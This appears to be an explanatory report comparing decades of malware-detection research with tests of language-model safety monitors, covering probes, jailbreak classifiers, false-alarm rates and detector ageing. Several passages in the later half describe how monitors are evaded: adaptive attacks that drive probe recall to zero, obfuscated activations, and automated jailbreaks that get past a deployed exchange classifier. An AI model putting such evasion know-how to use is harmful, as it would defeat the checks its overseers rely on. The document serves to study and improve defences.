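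Testing methods also improved during 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the rewards it had offered between April and September for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. Those classifiers aren't necessarily the same as the system from January. But if automated testing can now find more jailbreaks than hundreds of people competing for money, a system tested only by humans has not had the hardest test available to its developer.

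## What did malware detection learn about evasion?

Malware is any program written to do harm, such as a virus or a tool that steals passwords. Malware detectors face much the same problem as feature-level guardrails. Both monitor a few properties that tend to accompany harm, while attackers can change what they submit. Researchers have worked on this problem for about 40 years and have moved through several kinds of detector, mostly because each one monitored a property that malware didn't need in order to do harm.

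| Detector | What it monitors | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Byte signatures | Known sequences of bytes or instructions | The same malware written differently |
| Analysis of meaning | What the code would do, worked out without running it | Code whose effects are too hard to work out in advance |
| Behaviour monitoring | What a running program does | Harmful behaviour that resembles normal behaviour |
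| Learned classifiers | Many measured properties, weighted by training | Malware that works without the properties that gave it away |

### Byte signatures

A signature is a sequence of bytes or instructions found in known malware. A virus scanner searches files for every signature in its database and raises an alarm when it finds one. Signature matching is fast and causes few false alarms, but somebody has to find and analyse the malware first.

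A signature can also depend on something incidental. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a simple virus that writes the number 1234567 at the start of each program it infects. A scanner that searches for this number catches the virus every time. But the virus would work equally well with any other number, so the scanner isn't detecting what makes the program a virus.

Real scanners had the same weakness. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial scanners and found that simple changes to the code of known viruses defeated all of them. They describe detection as a game in which one side disguises code and the other removes the disguise.

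### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. The proof assumes that a perfect detector D exists and derives a contradiction:

1. D takes any program, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
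2. Someone can therefore write a program P that contains D and runs it on P itself.
3. P is written to do nothing if D answers "virus". P then infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong.
4. P is written to infect another program if D answers "not a virus". P is then a virus, so D is wrong again.
5. D gives a wrong answer about P either way, so D isn't perfect. The same construction works against any proposed detector.

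Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it correctly for every input. Cohen used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other undecidable problems in malware analysis, such as matching programs to templates of malicious code and detecting behaviour that starts only when some condition is met.

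Cohen argued that monitoring a program's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. In his example, a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, although this is ordinary work for a compiler. It does this only for certain inputs, and recognising those inputs in advance means judging them by their appearance, which the proof had already ruled out.

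This second argument is weaker, because a monitor can observe what the compiler does instead of predicting it. But someone would still have to define which actions are legitimate, because viruses use the same operating system services as other programs.

The proof also leaves a lot of room for useful detectors. It rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it doesn't show how often a detector must fail on the programs people actually run. It also allows detectors that err in only one direction. For example, a scanner that flags every program catches every virus, but it is useless because it flags every harmless program too. As Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and the sensible aim is a method that works well in practice.

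Cohen similarly concluded that no detector can catch every virus, although every virus can be caught by some detector. He therefore suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms, and reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold. He expected that a virus whose author knew the threshold could stay below it, but only by spreading slowly. The detector would then limit the damage even without raising an alarm.

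He also thought that users should have different defences. If everyone used the same one, a single virus that defeated it would work everywhere.

### Working out what code does

Many sequences of instructions have the same effect. A program can double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two, and a signature for one version doesn't match the other. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) proposed a detector that looks for effects instead. It uses templates that describe a malicious behaviour in general terms, with placeholders for details such as where the program stores a value. A program matches a template if part of it has the effects the template describes.

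This is much harder to evade than a byte signature, but the detector has to work out the program's effects without running it, which is called static analysis. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that disguised programs could evade advanced static detectors. They also proved that analysing some programs exactly is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known fast general solution.

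Cohen proved that no algorithm can always answer certain questions correctly. The result from Moser and colleagues adds a practical obstacle to this theoretical one, because even when a question does have an answer, a scanner may not be able to find it in any reasonable time. A malware author therefore needs only to make the analysis take too long.

Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis alone might not be enough, and that detectors also need to observe programs while they run. Even when code is hard to interpret in advance, the computer has to execute particular instructions. A monitor can record those instructions, so many ways of disguising code no longer work once the program runs.

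However, a single run may not reveal everything a program can do. Cohen's example virus does its damage only when a trigger condition is met, such as a certain date. If the condition isn't met during the test, the monitor records no damage and the program may look harmless.

### Profiles of normal behaviour

Researchers had begun monitoring the behaviour of running programs well before these results. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) were inspired by the immune system, which can respond to germs it has never encountered. They described what a program normally does, rather than what attacks look like, and treated departures from normal behaviour as suspicious.

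Forrest and colleagues monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program has to make these calls to damage the system. The complete sequence of calls differs on almost every run, but they found that short stretches of it are very consistent.

Their paper illustrates the method with this sequence of eight calls:

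open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here mmap makes a file or other data available in memory, and getrlimit asks how much of a resource the program may use. For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
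| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Suppose a new run is the same except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four of its pairs are missing from the table. For example, open now comes two places after read, where the table allows only mmap. A run of eight calls has 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 pairs to check, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

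The main experiment used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent 112 test messages designed to cover its normal behaviour and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the profile had only about 1,500 entries. It covered roughly one in two million of the possible sequences, which left many others that could reveal abnormal behaviour.

These are the mismatch rates against the sendmail profile, again with a window of six:

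| Activity | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary programs | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Successful intrusions through sendmail | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Failed intrusions | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Messages forwarded in an endless loop by mistake | 1.8% |

All of the successful intrusions left some trace, although the profile contained no information about attacks. But the method measures how unusual behaviour is rather than how harmful it is, and the forwarding loop, which was only a configuration error, had a higher mismatch rate than two of the successful intrusions. No threshold on this rate could have caught all the intrusions and ignored the loop.

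The experiment also didn't measure false alarms in ordinary use. Sendmail's normal runs had no mismatches, but the researchers had built the profile from those same runs. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later also collected normal behaviour from real users, in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

Forrest and colleagues expected to miss intrusions in which the program took only its usual steps. They also expected to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password, since every program would then behave normally.

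### Harmful behaviour that looks normal

Wagner and Soto's 2002 paper *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* showed that an intrusion could evade one published detection system while appearing to behave normally. Such evasions became commonly known as "mimicry attacks", and much of the later research was on preventing them.

*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) explains why such attacks are possible. A running computer can be in many states, each of which includes the contents of its memory, and the safe ones form a set S. A monitor can't observe the complete state, so it checks a few features and accepts the set A of all states in which those features look normal. If A contains any state outside S, some harmful behaviour will pass as normal.

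Suppose a monitor records the order of system calls but not which files they access. Opening a holiday photo and opening a list of passwords then produce the same record, so adjusting the threshold can't separate them.

Monitoring more features can help. Wagner and Soto had demonstrated an attack that made the sequence of system calls look normal. Kruegel and colleagues built a detector that examined the details of each call, such as file names, and it caught the attack because those details were unusual. They didn't claim that their method would catch every mimicry attack, since another attack might have ordinary details too.

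The extra features can also cause more false alarms. A monitor that distinguishes ten patterns of calls has at most ten to learn. If it also distinguishes ten kinds of detail, there are up to 100 combinations, and many harmless ones may be missing from the training data. Each of those can cause a false alarm later. Inoue and Somayaji compared several systems and found that false alarm rates appeared to rise with the number of states a monitor could distinguish, as far as the published data allowed a comparison.

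Some researchers tried to avoid this by deriving the profile from the program's code instead of from observed behaviour. The profile then accepts every path through the code, including paths no user has taken yet, so there are practically no false alarms. But it also accepts an attack that uses an existing path, such as one through a faulty password check. Most of the attacks in the 1996 study exploited programming errors or dangerous built-in functions rather than inserting new code. A profile based only on normal use could detect some of these attacks because they took unusual paths, even though the program allowed them.

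Inoue and Somayaji concluded that detectors with better resistance to mimicry had performed worse overall. They considered false alarms and the range of attacks a detector could catch at least as important as resistance to mimicry. Somayaji had helped develop the original method, so he had some reason to defend it. But the trade-off is real, and a test that covers only mimicry attacks won't show it.

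### Changing a vector or changing a program

Learned classifiers became common because analysts could not write rules for every new kind of malware. Like a probe, such a classifier learns from labelled examples, but its input is a feature vector, a list of measured properties of a file. The classifier can combine thousands of weak clues and may recognise malware that no analyst has seen. Some of these classifiers are more than 99% accurate on ordinary test files.

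Researchers often test such classifiers by changing the numbers in a feature vector until the verdict changes. An attacker can't do this directly and has to produce a real program whose measurements give the desired result, much as a user can change a language model's activations only through the text of a prompt. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what makes the real task harder. An altered program has to satisfy four constraints:

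- The attacker must be able to make the changes. In some cases it is possible to add things to a program but not to remove them.
- The program must still do what the attacker wants.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive automatic processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

If x is the original feature vector, an attacker may want to change it by some amount δ. Making that change in a working program usually changes other features too. A new function may need supporting code, for instance, and the classifier measures that code as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, written η:

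features of the altered program = x + δ + η

Suppose a linear classifier gives a malicious program a score of 1.0 and flags anything above zero. By itself, a change δ would lower the score by 1.5, to −0.5, and the program would pass. If the side effects raise the score by 0.8, the modified program scores 0.3 and the classifier still flags it. Side effects can also lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

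Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working program can evade the classifier only if some permitted feature vector also evades it. The reverse doesn't always hold, because there may be no working program with that vector. They also proved that the reverse does hold if the attacker can make every permitted change to the features exactly, without side effects. Images come close to this condition, since an attacker can change one pixel without changing the others.

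An evasive vector is therefore a warning to developers, not proof of a practical attack. If a developer could prove that no permitted vector evades the classifier, then no working program could evade it either, provided the permitted changes include every change a real attacker can make. Ordinary testing doesn't establish this, because failing to find an evasive vector doesn't prove that none exists.

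The constraints make evasion harder but don't prevent it. In experiments with 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues produced working malicious apps that evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it.

### Features that malware needs

Malware can easily lose some features, but it needs others to work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied this difference in malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the file from doing harm.

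The researchers tested four classifiers. Two examined a file's structure, meaning how its parts refer to one another. The other two were versions of PDFRate, which examines a file's content and details such as its size and author. One version used each feature's numerical value, and the other used only whether the feature was present.

An automated attack tried to produce a harmful variant of each of 100 malicious files that the classifier would accept. The researchers ran the variants in an isolated test system to check that they still behaved maliciously. They then retrained the classifiers in two ways, using either feature vectors altered on paper or working files produced by the attack. The table shows the percentage of the 100 files for which the attack failed:

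| Classifier | Original | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on working files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost (structure) | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, measured values | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, present or absent | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Accuracy on ordinary files didn't predict how well a detector resisted evasion. Both original versions of PDFRate had an AUROC above 0.999, yet the attack defeated one on 98 of the 100 files and the other, which recorded features only as present or absent, on none. The researchers were surprised that this change in how features were recorded had such a large effect. Hidost, a newer version of SL2013 redesigned partly to resist evasion, did worse than SL2013.

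Retraining on altered vectors worked well for PDFRate but much less well for the structural classifiers. This kind of retraining assumes that an attacker can change any feature, including those the file needs to do harm, so some of the training goes toward catching files that couldn't work. After retraining, most of the classifiers also caught less of the ordinary malware at very low false positive rates.

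Tong and colleagues improved the method by keeping the conserved features fixed when they altered the vectors. For example, a PDF that attacks through a script needs the part of the file that contains or starts the script, but not an author's name. With this restriction, retraining on vectors worked for the structural classifiers too.

A developer can't find conserved features just by choosing those that best separate malicious files from harmless ones. Missing author names may be common in malicious PDFs because attackers don't bother to fill them in, but attackers could easily start adding them. The structures that a script needs also occur in many harmless PDFs. To find out what malware needs, researchers have to change a feature and check whether the file still does harm. In Tong's tests, standard statistical methods for selecting features neither found the conserved ones nor produced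 robust classifiers.

Conserved features limit what an attacker can change, but they are not enough to detect malware on their own because harmless files can have them too. They are also useful only if the detector measures them correctly. A detector may fail to recognise a script in a file, in which case the measured feature disappears but the harmful function remains.

The near-perfect results for retraining on working files came from testing the classifiers against the same attack they had been trained to resist. These classifiers were fragile against other attacks, so a high score against one known attack, even a realistic one, is weak evidence that a classifier will resist the next. The classifiers retrained with conserved features did well against all the attacks tested, including some that hid conserved features from the detector.

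### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000) applied this point to computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is:

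p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of the roughly 1,095 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct.

Better recall hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all 100 harmful requests, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise the figure to 49%. This is why Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of an intrusion detector. In his example, 20 of a million records a day come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, a detector that catches all 20 can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records.

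The base rate in a test can hide this problem. If half of a million test requests are harmful, the same detector from the first example produces 475,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 99.9% of its alarms are correct. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in this way, but they are of little use for estimating an analyst's workload unless the base rate is also known.

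### Detectors that age

Both malware and harmless software change, so a classifier gradually goes out of date. It may miss new malware and flag new harmless programs that differ from the old ones. Tests often hide this by splitting files at random into training and test sets. The classifier then trains on some files that are newer than some of those it is tested on, which can't happen in real use.

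Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) examined the problem in *TESSERACT*, using about 129,000 Android apps from three years. They proposed that every training file should be older than every test file, that malicious and harmless files should come from the same periods, and that the test should contain a realistic share of malware. The second rule matters because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise a file's age. Under these rules, published classifiers did considerably worse than originally reported.

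The researchers also recommended reporting performance for each period instead of one average. A classifier that catches 95% of malware in the first month and 55% in the last might average 75%, the same as one that stays at 75% throughout. The first needs retraining, and the second may need a better design. Retraining can make a large difference. Pierazzi and colleagues targeted an old linear classifier in their study because earlier work had shown that it still performed among the best if retrained often.

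Results can also mislead for reasons other than time. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. The ten errors included using unrepresentative data, letting information from the test set influence training, ignoring the base rate, and testing only in a laboratory.

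In one of their examples, a widely used collection of Android apps, the harmless apps came mostly from Google's own store, while many malicious ones came from other stores. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising the store. Fomin found the same kind of shortcut in probes that had learned to recognise a dataset.

Newer datasets allow better tests. *LAMDA* (Haque and colleagues, 2025) contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and standard classifiers still lost accuracy as the test apps became newer. *EMBER2024* (Joyce and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats. It includes a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products initially missed. This set is useful because ordinary test sets contain mostly malware that some product has already recognised, which may be easier to catch.

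### Lessons from malware detection

1. No detector can be right about every program, but a detector that makes mistakes can still be useful.
2. A detector should monitor what malware needs in order to work, because attackers can change anything else at little cost.
3. Harmful and harmless programs that look identical to a monitor need another source of information, not another threshold.
4. Monitoring more details makes evasion harder but can cause more false alarms.
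5. A robustness test should use working malware and several kinds of attack, including some that the developers did not train against.
6. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether anyone can act on the alarms.
7. Developers should test a detector on files newer than its training data and keep retraining it.

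## Do tests of language-model monitors bear out the malware lessons?

Tests of language-model monitors mostly bear out the malware lessons. Like malware detectors, these monitors can fail when a tester adapts to them, raise too many false alarms and lose accuracy over time. The comparison is least certain for the most hopeful lesson, that a detector should monitor what an attack needs to work, because researchers have only indirect evidence about which internal features a harmful answer needs.

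| Lesson from malware | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| No detector can be perfect, but an imperfect one can be useful | Holds |
| Monitor what the attack needs | Partly supported, and largely untested |
| Cases that look identical need another source of information | Holds |
| More detail makes evasion harder but raises more false alarms | Mixed |
| Test with working attacks of several kinds | Holds strongly |
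| The false positive rate decides whether alarms are useful | Holds |
| Test on newer data and keep retraining | Holds, and changes to the model matter too |

### The impossibility proof carries over

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved a counterpart of Cohen's theorem about viruses. They showed that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a list of phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do harm when run, because no algorithm can work out what every program will do. Any guard that blocks all the harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. *LLM Censorship* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about programs in a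 model's output.

Like Cohen's proof, the theorem sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in practice. Real services also limit the length of a reply, so only finitely many replies are possible. A perfect guard for those replies therefore exists in principle, as an enormous list, though nobody could write it.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) show that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe by themselves. This supports looking at a model's internals, but it doesn't show that a probe, which reads very little of them, is enough.

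Cohen also concluded that for any given virus, there is a detector that can catch it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. It tested four internal detectors on 12 families of known jailbreaks. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, the internal detectors caught at most 10% of one family on any model, but a simple check for improbable text caught all of that family on three of the four models.

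### Tests that adapt to the monitor

Some malware classifiers passed every ordinary test and then failed almost completely on files made to evade them. Probes can fail in the same way. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that adaptive attacks could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while jailbreaks succeeded 90% of the time.

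This proves that obfuscated activations exist, but it doesn't show how often anyone could produce them against a deployed guardrail. The testers could inspect both the model and the monitor, which users of Claude or Gemini can't do.

But hiding the monitor doesn't make a service safe. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that one automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past an exchange classifier that Anthropic had deployed. That classifier reads text, so the result doesn't show whether a probe would have caught the same requests.

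Security researchers have long held that a system's protection shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret (Kerckhoffs's principle). Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite this principle as the reason to test defences with full access. A monitor that fails such a test may still stop most people, but partly because they don't know how it works.

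Research monitors also differ from deployed ones in ways that could make the deployed ones either harder or easier to evade, and nobody knows which effect is larger. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers can train production probes against evasive activations, which researchers often don't do. But real services tolerate far fewer false alarms, so their monitors need a higher threshold, which is easier for an attack to stay below.

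Other adaptive tests have had varied results. In 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on the model's replies partly resisted attacks on one model and failed on another. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found that a steering defence against prompt injection largely worked but only partly resisted one type of attack. The last two findings come from people testing their own defences, and the results for the earlier 12 suggest that such tests are often too easy.

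Bailey's team also found that some probe designs were more robust than others, much as one of the two versions of PDFRate resisted evasion better than the other.

### Why a fixed probe gives no guarantee

Many different internal states can lead a model to the same output, and a probe measures only a small part of each state. Suppose a model's output depends on the sum of two numbers in its activation, and a probe flags the activation if the first number is above 2. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both add up to 4, so they produce the same output, but the probe flags only (3, 1).

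Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small change Δh in the activation, the change in the output is roughly

Δo = J Δh

where J is a table of numbers that records how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. If J Δh is zero, the output stays the same. An activation with d numbers has d − r independent directions of this kind, where r is the number of independent directions that do affect the output.

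When a model's activations change by Δh, a linear probe's score changes by w · Δh, where w is the probe's weight vector. The probe is vulnerable if some change lowers the score without affecting the output. It would be safe from such changes only if w had no component along any direction that doesn't affect the output, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Training fits the probe to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, whether or not the model uses the difference.

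A guardrail can still use a signal that has no effect on the model's reply. But losing that signal doesn't make the reply worse, so little stops an attacker from removing it to avoid the monitor.

The algebra holds only for small changes, and users can't choose activations directly. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested traits such as formality and politeness on two small models and found that adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector hardly changed its effect. But a random change in a space with thousands of dimensions may be too weak to matter, so these experiments support the claim less than the algebra does.

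Adding dimensions to the probe isn't an obvious remedy either. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined a type of probe that reads a prompt's final token along only a few directions. The jailbreaks it caught still lay well along the direction that separates plainly harmful prompts from harmless ones, while those it missed had moved away from that direction. Probes that read more directions didn't reliably catch more jailbreaks.

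### What the model needs in order to answer

The counterargument is that a model can answer a request only if its activations still contain the information the answer depends on. If a monitor read that information, a jailbreak could not avoid the monitor without spoiling the answer.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives mathematical support for part of this. It proves that, for almost all settings of a standard model's weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last token. A disguised request therefore can't produce exactly the same activations as an innocent one. The paper also presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations.

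The theorem rules out the idea that harmful requests vanish from the activations, but it doesn't provide a way to detect them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that although the activations determine the prompt, computing it from them efficiently is difficult. Even perfect recovery would only return the prompt's text, and a guardrail would still have to work out what a disguised request means.

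The features a model uses to produce its answer are a better candidate. To explain how to attack a computer system, a model has to represent something about the system and the steps involved. Those features would correspond to the conserved features that Tong and colleagues found in malicious PDFs. An equivalent test would suppress a monitored feature and check whether the model's harmful answers become useless. Most published tests of guardrails report only whether the feature separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

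As with PDFs, even a feature that every harmful answer needs might not be enough to identify harmful answers, because harmless ones can need it too. A monitor would then have to recognise a combination of such features that is rare in legitimate work.

### What a disguise costs

Researchers have indirect evidence about the features a model needs. If evading a monitor makes the model's answers worse, the monitored features probably include some of them. Bailey's team found that evading monitors reduced models' performance on the complex task of writing SQL, a language for querying databases. They call this loss an obfuscation tax. It is the most direct evidence that a model's reliance on the monitored features can give internal monitors some protection, although the 90% success rate in other tests shows that the protection is far from complete.

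Most other studies measure what jailbreaks cost in general, whether or not an internal monitor was present. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the capability cost as the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

cost = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

The loss in accuracy covers only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so a refusal doesn't raise it. If a model gets 80% right without safeguards and 60% right when jailbroken, it has lost 25% of its accuracy.

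Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so the team used harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. In another version, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve dangerous objects. They could also measure how well the same model did before it learned to refuse, which gave them a baseline.

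Of the eight jailbreaks tested, some reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92% while others hardly reduced it, even when both kinds almost always got an answer. Counting successful jailbreaks can therefore greatly overstate the danger of some methods.

Cunningham and colleagues found large losses in accuracy on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two disguises that had got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above 25% remained.

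| Condition | Accuracy | Capability cost | Accuracy above guessing that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | none | 100% |
| One disguise | 32.3% | 56% | 15% |
| The other disguise | 49% | 34% | 49% |

The first disguise left the model only slightly better than guessing, while with the other it kept about half of its advantage over guessing. These losses did little to reassure Cunningham's team, who thought the difference between the two showed that attackers could probably find disguises that weaken the model less.

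Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, have since found that jailbreaks impair stronger models less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, they asked the questions in ten ways and kept the best score, since someone who wanted a good answer would also try several. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because the stronger models could understand disguised text that the weaker ones couldn't.

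Nikolić's team had found no such advantage for larger models. They compared sizes within one generation of Meta's Llama models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The newer result is more relevant to current systems because it comes from much more capable models and from jailbreaks that people had used against real safeguards.

Jailbreaks still impair difficult reasoning more than recall. Averaged over all the Claude models, they reduced performance by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on knowledge. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, some jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Small errors may build up over a long task, although the researchers didn't test that explanation. The loss of capability therefore protects much less against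 a person who needs one fact than against someone trying to automate a complicated attack on a company.

Zhu's team advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when arguing that the model is safe. The automated attack that got past the exchange classifier reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and prompts that the classifier scored lower didn't produce worse answers.

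That last finding may not apply to internal monitors. Words that the main model ignores can mislead a separate classifier. A probe reads the activations that the main model uses, so it may be harder to mislead the probe without degrading the answer. Bailey's result on SQL fits this explanation, but the explanation needs testing on models as capable as Opus 4.6, where disguising a request now degrades the answer so little.

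The comparison with malware holds only partly, because a disguised request still gets an answer, whereas a malicious PDF is usually harmless without its script. The answers to disguised requests also get better as models improve.

### Detection rules that developers can share

Security teams have long shared rules for detecting attacks, such as Snort rules for network traffic and YARA rules for files. GAVEL, by Rozenfeld and colleagues, extends this practice to language-model activations. It combines 23 elements of behaviour, such as building trust or mentioning payment, into rules that detect nine kinds of misuse.

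Because GAVEL's rules and training examples are text, developers can exchange them. Each developer runs the examples through its own model, records the activations and trains a classifier to recognise the elements, but the rules can stay the same. When a rule triggers an alarm, a reviewer can see which elements were present and on which words, unlike with a single harm score.

The researchers tested GAVEL mainly on Mistral-7B, using conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote. Its average AUROC was 0.99, and it flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on the same subjects. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse reached 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. The elements also carried over from English to Spanish and Mandarin, with a recall of 86% to 98% in the four categories tested.

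False alarms were more common on conversations from other sources. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of the dialogues in one public collection and 8.8% of those in another, UltraChat. Some of its rules are very broad. The election propaganda rule requires only two elements, creating content and electoral politics, and a school essay could contain both.

GAVEL's rules may come closer than a general harm score to what an attack needs. A scam that works by intimidation has to include a threat, and Rozenfeld's team argues that suppressing the threat would defeat the scam's purpose. When harmless talk diluted the harmful content in conversations, GAVEL's recall stayed above 85%, while the recall of GPT-4, used as a text monitor, fell as low as 12% in one category. But those conversations weren't designed to evade GAVEL. The team leaves attacks that avoid the elements to future work, so nobody knows whether attacks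 have to keep them.

Shared rules can also miss new kinds of attack, an old weakness of rule-based defenses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, reports that rule-based systems struggle with new techniques that match no existing pattern. That finding concerns rules about text, and GAVEL's elements depend less on wording. But someone still has to think of a kind of misuse before writing a rule against it, and attackers can read a public rule as easily as defenders can.

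### False alarms at realistic thresholds

One lesson from malware research is that a detector can rank cases well and still be of little use at the threshold a service needs. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem with internal detectors on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught only 17% of the jailbreaks at a target false positive rate of 1%. No internal detector caught more than 41.6% on average across the 12 families.

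If 100 of a million requests are harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, a monitor with that recall and a 1% false positive rate catches about 42 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms are correct. Nobody could usefully review the flagged requests by hand. A cascade could still send them to a better check, but about 58 harmful requests would never reach that check.

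Some of the misses were narrow. Lowering one detector's threshold raised its detection of one family of prompts from 11% to 100%, while its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The detector had responded to those prompts, but their scores were bunched just below the original threshold. This resembles the case where harm-linked features appear too weakly, and better training might separate the scores. Other detectors scored the same family no higher than harmless prompts, so changing their thresholds would not have helped.

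The thresholds also depended on the harmless prompts used to set them. The researchers first chose thresholds that flagged 5% of a tidy public collection of instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold with real prompts reduced false alarms, but the detector also caught fewer attacks.

Anthropic's probe did much better, letting through about 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That probe covers one subject area, reads both the prompt and the reply, and was trained on data made for the purpose. The comparison suggests that internal monitors don't have to miss many attacks when false alarms are kept low, although many published designs do.

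Tests give less consistent support to the malware lesson that extra detail causes more false alarms. At the same false positive rate, Anthropic's probe did better when it read more layers, presumably because it had enough training data to learn which details mattered. But wider readouts didn't reliably help in *Before the Last Token*.

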